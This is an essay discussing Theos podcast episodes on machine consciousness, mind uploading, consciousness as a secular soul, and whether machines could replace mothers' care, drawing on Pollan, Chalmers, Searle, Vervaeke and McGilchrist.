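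We have good reason to distrust a chatbot that says it is sad, because it learned to write about sadness from people who had been sad and could produce the same sentences whether or not it felt anything.

The argument is much weaker as a prediction about every possible machine. In 2019 Damasio himself, with Kingson Man, proposed robots with soft, easily damaged bodies that would monitor their own condition and act to preserve it. They hoped this would give the robots something like feelings. If feeling comes from having a body to look after, engineers may be able to build such a body. Pollan also says nobody knows how three pounds of "tofu-like substance" produces experience, and there are more than 22 competing theories, according to a digest of another interview on the podcast-summary site StationLM. Given that ignorance, one can call machine consciousness unlikely but can hardly say "never",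 a word that may have come from the headline writer.

### Uploading minds

According to its chapter marks, Theos' *Psychedelics, Consciousness and Changing Your Mind* has a chapter of nearly 16 minutes, by far the longest before Oldfield's closing reflection. In the chapter's label, the producers wrote that Silicon Valley wants to upload the soul and that this is terrifying, though Pollan may have been calmer about it.

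Mind uploading is the hypothetical copying of a person's mind or consciousness into a computer. In the usual proposal, a machine scans a brain finely enough to record every neuron and connection, programmers model how each neuron responds to its neighbours, and a computer runs the model. In 2024 researchers published a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, compared with about 86 billion in a human brain.

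People who expect uploading to work usually think that a mind depends on how its parts are organised, not on what they are made of. Philosophers call this functionalism. For a functionalist, pain is whatever state is caused by injury and makes a creature flinch, complain and avoid the same thing next time. Neurons can fill this role, but so could anything else with the right organisation, just as two people can play the same game of chess with wooden pieces or by post.

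David Chalmers gave a well-known argument for this in the 1990s. Suppose surgeons replace a woman's neurons one at a time with silicon chips that respond to every signal exactly as the neurons did, so her behaviour never changes. If she is no longer conscious by the end, then either her consciousness vanished with a single replacement, or it faded gradually while she sincerely insisted that colours looked as bright as ever. Chalmers found it easier to believe that she would still be conscious.

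Someone who shares Pollan's view should question whether the chips could do everything neurons do. Neurons respond to hormones, blood sugar and much else, and a device that did the same might have to be practically alive. The philosopher John Searle had a more basic objection: a computer simulation of a storm doesn't get anyone wet, so there is no reason to expect a simulated brain to be conscious. Functionalists reply that a computer simulating addition really does add, so the disagreement is about whether consciousness is more like rain or arithmetic. This is very hard to test, because a faithful copy of a person would say it was conscious either way.

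Even if the functionalists are right, uploading may not give its customers what they want. A scan that left the brain intact would produce two people with the same memories, and the one in the hospital bed would still die. A scan that destroyed the brain might be no better for the patient. Functionalism also doesn't imply that today's chatbots, which are organised very differently from brains, are conscious, so Pollan could be right about chatbots even if he is wrong about uploads.

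### Consciousness in place of the soul

The hope of uploading resembles an older hope about the soul, and a later chapter of the episode is labelled "Consciousness as the secular word for soul". On another podcast, Pollan said that Galileo left the soul, meaning subjective experience, to the Church (transcript in The Singju Post, 2026). If so, scientists who study consciousness are trying to reclaim a subject that earlier scientists gave up.

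But the soul gave human worth a firmer basis than consciousness can. In Christian teaching, a newborn baby has a soul as much as a bishop does, and keeps it through dreamless sleep. Consciousness comes and goes, and many animals have it. Anyone who bases human worth on consciousness has to decide whether a patient in a deep coma still has that worth. They also have to accept that a conscious machine, if anyone builds one, would matter too. They may well be right about the machine, but then consciousness can't give people a worth that no machine could share.

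As a Christian, Oldfield has another basis for human worth. About four and a half minutes of the Pollan episode, according to its chapter marks, are about her encounter with God at the age of 11. A person can reasonably change their life because of such an experience, but it is weak evidence for anyone else. Pollan's experiences with psychedelics raise the same difficulty, since they can be overwhelming without showing what caused them.

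Pollan recommends what he calls "consciousness hygiene", according to StationLM. In 10% Happier's *Michael Pollan On*, he quotes a Netflix chief executive as saying the company was competing for people's sleep. The Sacred episode has a three-minute chapter on protecting one's inner life from algorithms. This advice doesn't depend on whether machines can be conscious, because people have good reason to care who fills their waking hours either way.

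### Whether machines could replace mothers

One of the last chapters in the Pollan episode is called "Why don't they just make a baby?", presumably a joke about people struggling to build a conscious being. A year earlier, the think tank Theos had asked how much of making and raising a baby people could hand over to machines in its four-part podcast series *Motherhood vs The Machine* (2025). Chine McDonald, Theos' director, made the series with Madeleine Pennington. Their experts included the writers Lucy Jones and Mary Harrington and the academic Charlotte Faircloth.

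The first episode, Theos' *Work* (2025), compares paid work with the unpaid work of mothering, and McDonald and Pennington talk about becoming mothers while holding jobs. The next two are about whether machines could carry and feed babies, and the last is about whether grief is inevitable in motherhood. McDonald also discussed the series with Oldfield in a bonus episode of *The Sacred*.

*Introducing Motherhood vs The Machine* (McDonald, 2025) begins with Simone de Beauvoir's argument that technology could help free women from their unequal status. McDonald grants that most people would celebrate fertility treatment, formula milk and machines that rock babies to sleep, but artificial wombs seem to her a more profound change. In 2017 researchers in Philadelphia kept premature lambs alive for up to four weeks in a bag of fluid. It is hard to object to a similar device for a baby born at 23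 weeks, which would replace an incubator and a ventilator, not a mother. Growing a baby outside the body from conception to birth would be different because the machine would replace the whole pregnancy.

Theos usefully describes motherhood as more than a set of tasks. A task is finished when it has the right result, so if the baby is full, it hardly matters who held the bottle. The person matters a great deal in a relationship, because the baby comes to know them and they care about this baby more than others. Fathers, adoptive parents and mothers who use formula all form such relationships, so a relationship can survive the loss of almost any one task. Oldfield's argument from inconvenience is most persuasive here, because the relationship probably can't survive the loss of all of them. A newborn gets to know people mainly while they feed, change and carry it.

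Evidence suggests that the tasks are not enough. From about 2000, researchers in Bucharest followed 136 young children from Romanian orphanages, where staff fed and washed them but worked in shifts and rarely got to know them well. The researchers randomly assigned half the children to foster families. Those children later had higher IQs and more secure attachments than those who stayed in institutional care, especially if they moved before age two.

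This partly supports McDonald. It suggests that small children need a steady, attentive carer, but it didn't test whether the carer has to be human, and doing so would be unethical. An engineer could promise a machine that never changes shift, remembers every bad night and doesn't lose its temper.

Theos lists sacrifice and vulnerability among the things that motherhood shows about being human. A mother who gets up at three in the morning gives up sleep that she wanted. A machine gives up nothing unless it also has wants, so the argument from care depends partly on whether machines are conscious and can feel. But care is a reason to value people even if the machine has no failings. Most parents would refuse to hand over a baby even to a perfect carer, because they want to know the child themselves.

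Leah Libresco Sargeant, a guest in April 2026, writes about receiving care. The de Nicola Center's *Leah Libresco Sargeant* (2025) describes her newsletter as about how to advocate for women in a world that treats them like defective men. In her book *The Dignity of Dependence*, she treats needing other people as a normal part of human life, not a failure. If she is right, comparing abilities is a poor way to judge what people are worth, since a laptop outperforms a baby at most tasks. Dependence alone doesn't separate people from machines, because data centres depend on engineers. But abandoning a baby wrongs the baby, and it is hard to see how unplugging a data centre could wrong it unless something in it can suffer.

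Caring also changes the carer, as Oldfield discussed with the cognitive scientist John Vervaeke in Theos' *John Vervaeke on Fundamentalism Trauma, and Embodying Wisdom* (2023). She wondered whether women's biology makes it slightly harder for them to live too much in their heads. Vervaeke thought there was evidence for this, and said that women, as the main caregivers, have more access than men to "agapeic love", the self-giving kind. He added that many women fall short of the ideal, and that more are choosing not to give birth. If caring for someone gives access to this love, men could gain more access by doing more of the caring, and a machine that took over the work would deprive adults of some of that access, even if it looked after the baby well.

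### Kinds of knowing

Vervaeke did not discuss AI with Oldfield. He mentioned machines only once, when he said his own field began from the idea that humans "are not stimulus–response machines, they're meaning–making entities". He was describing the rejection of behaviourism, the school of psychology that explained behaviour as learned responses to stimuli. The remark is not an argument against thinking computers, because many of those who rejected behaviourism in the 1950s and 1960s compared the mind to a computer. Vervaeke counts himself in a later generation of researchers, who think minds depend on bodies and surroundings.

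He also told Oldfield that there are other kinds of knowing besides propositional knowing, which is knowing that something is true. Procedural knowing is knowing how to do something. Perspectival knowing is understanding what a situation is like from where one stands, and participatory knowing comes from belonging, as a daughter knows her family. A language model can state more facts than any person, and models that write and repair software have plenty of procedural knowledge too. Perspectival knowing looks like a firmer limit, but mainly because it sounds like another term for consciousness.

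Iain McGilchrist, who was on the podcast a week before Vervaeke, was blunter at Duke Divinity School. He said there that "we are nothing like machines", and that people think otherwise because of a narrow, grasping kind of attention, which he links to the left half of the brain. "Nothing like" is too strong, since a surgeon can replace a heart valve with a mechanical one. A more plausible claim is that comparing people to machines leaves out what matters most about people.

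Vervaeke thinks relationships matter most. He told Oldfield that he finds sacredness in relationships that have "reciprocal opening", in which seeing more deeply into something also opens him up. His examples are his partner, Sarah, and Plato's *Republic*. A book feels nothing, so the second example raises the question of whether a chatbot could also be one side of a sacred relationship. Vervaeke also said that people have to "love wisely" and that wisdom includes seeing through illusion. This suggests a difference between the two, because a user of an affectionate chatbot might come to think that it loves them back, while no reader of the *Republic* thinks that about the book.

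In her closing reflection, Oldfield said that Vervaeke's way of talking reminded her of the philosopher Martin Buber, who contrasted meeting someone as a "thou" with using them as an "it". Earlier she had said that people need relationships because God made them in his image, and "in the very being of God is love and relationship". If that is true, people don't have to outperform anything to be worth loving, and no advance in computing could make them worth less. Her explanation doesn't settle whether a machine could ever be conscious, and it is little help to a listener who doubts God's existence. Such a listener can still reach part of this conclusion without it, since few parents would love their daughter less on learning that a computer was better at mathematics.
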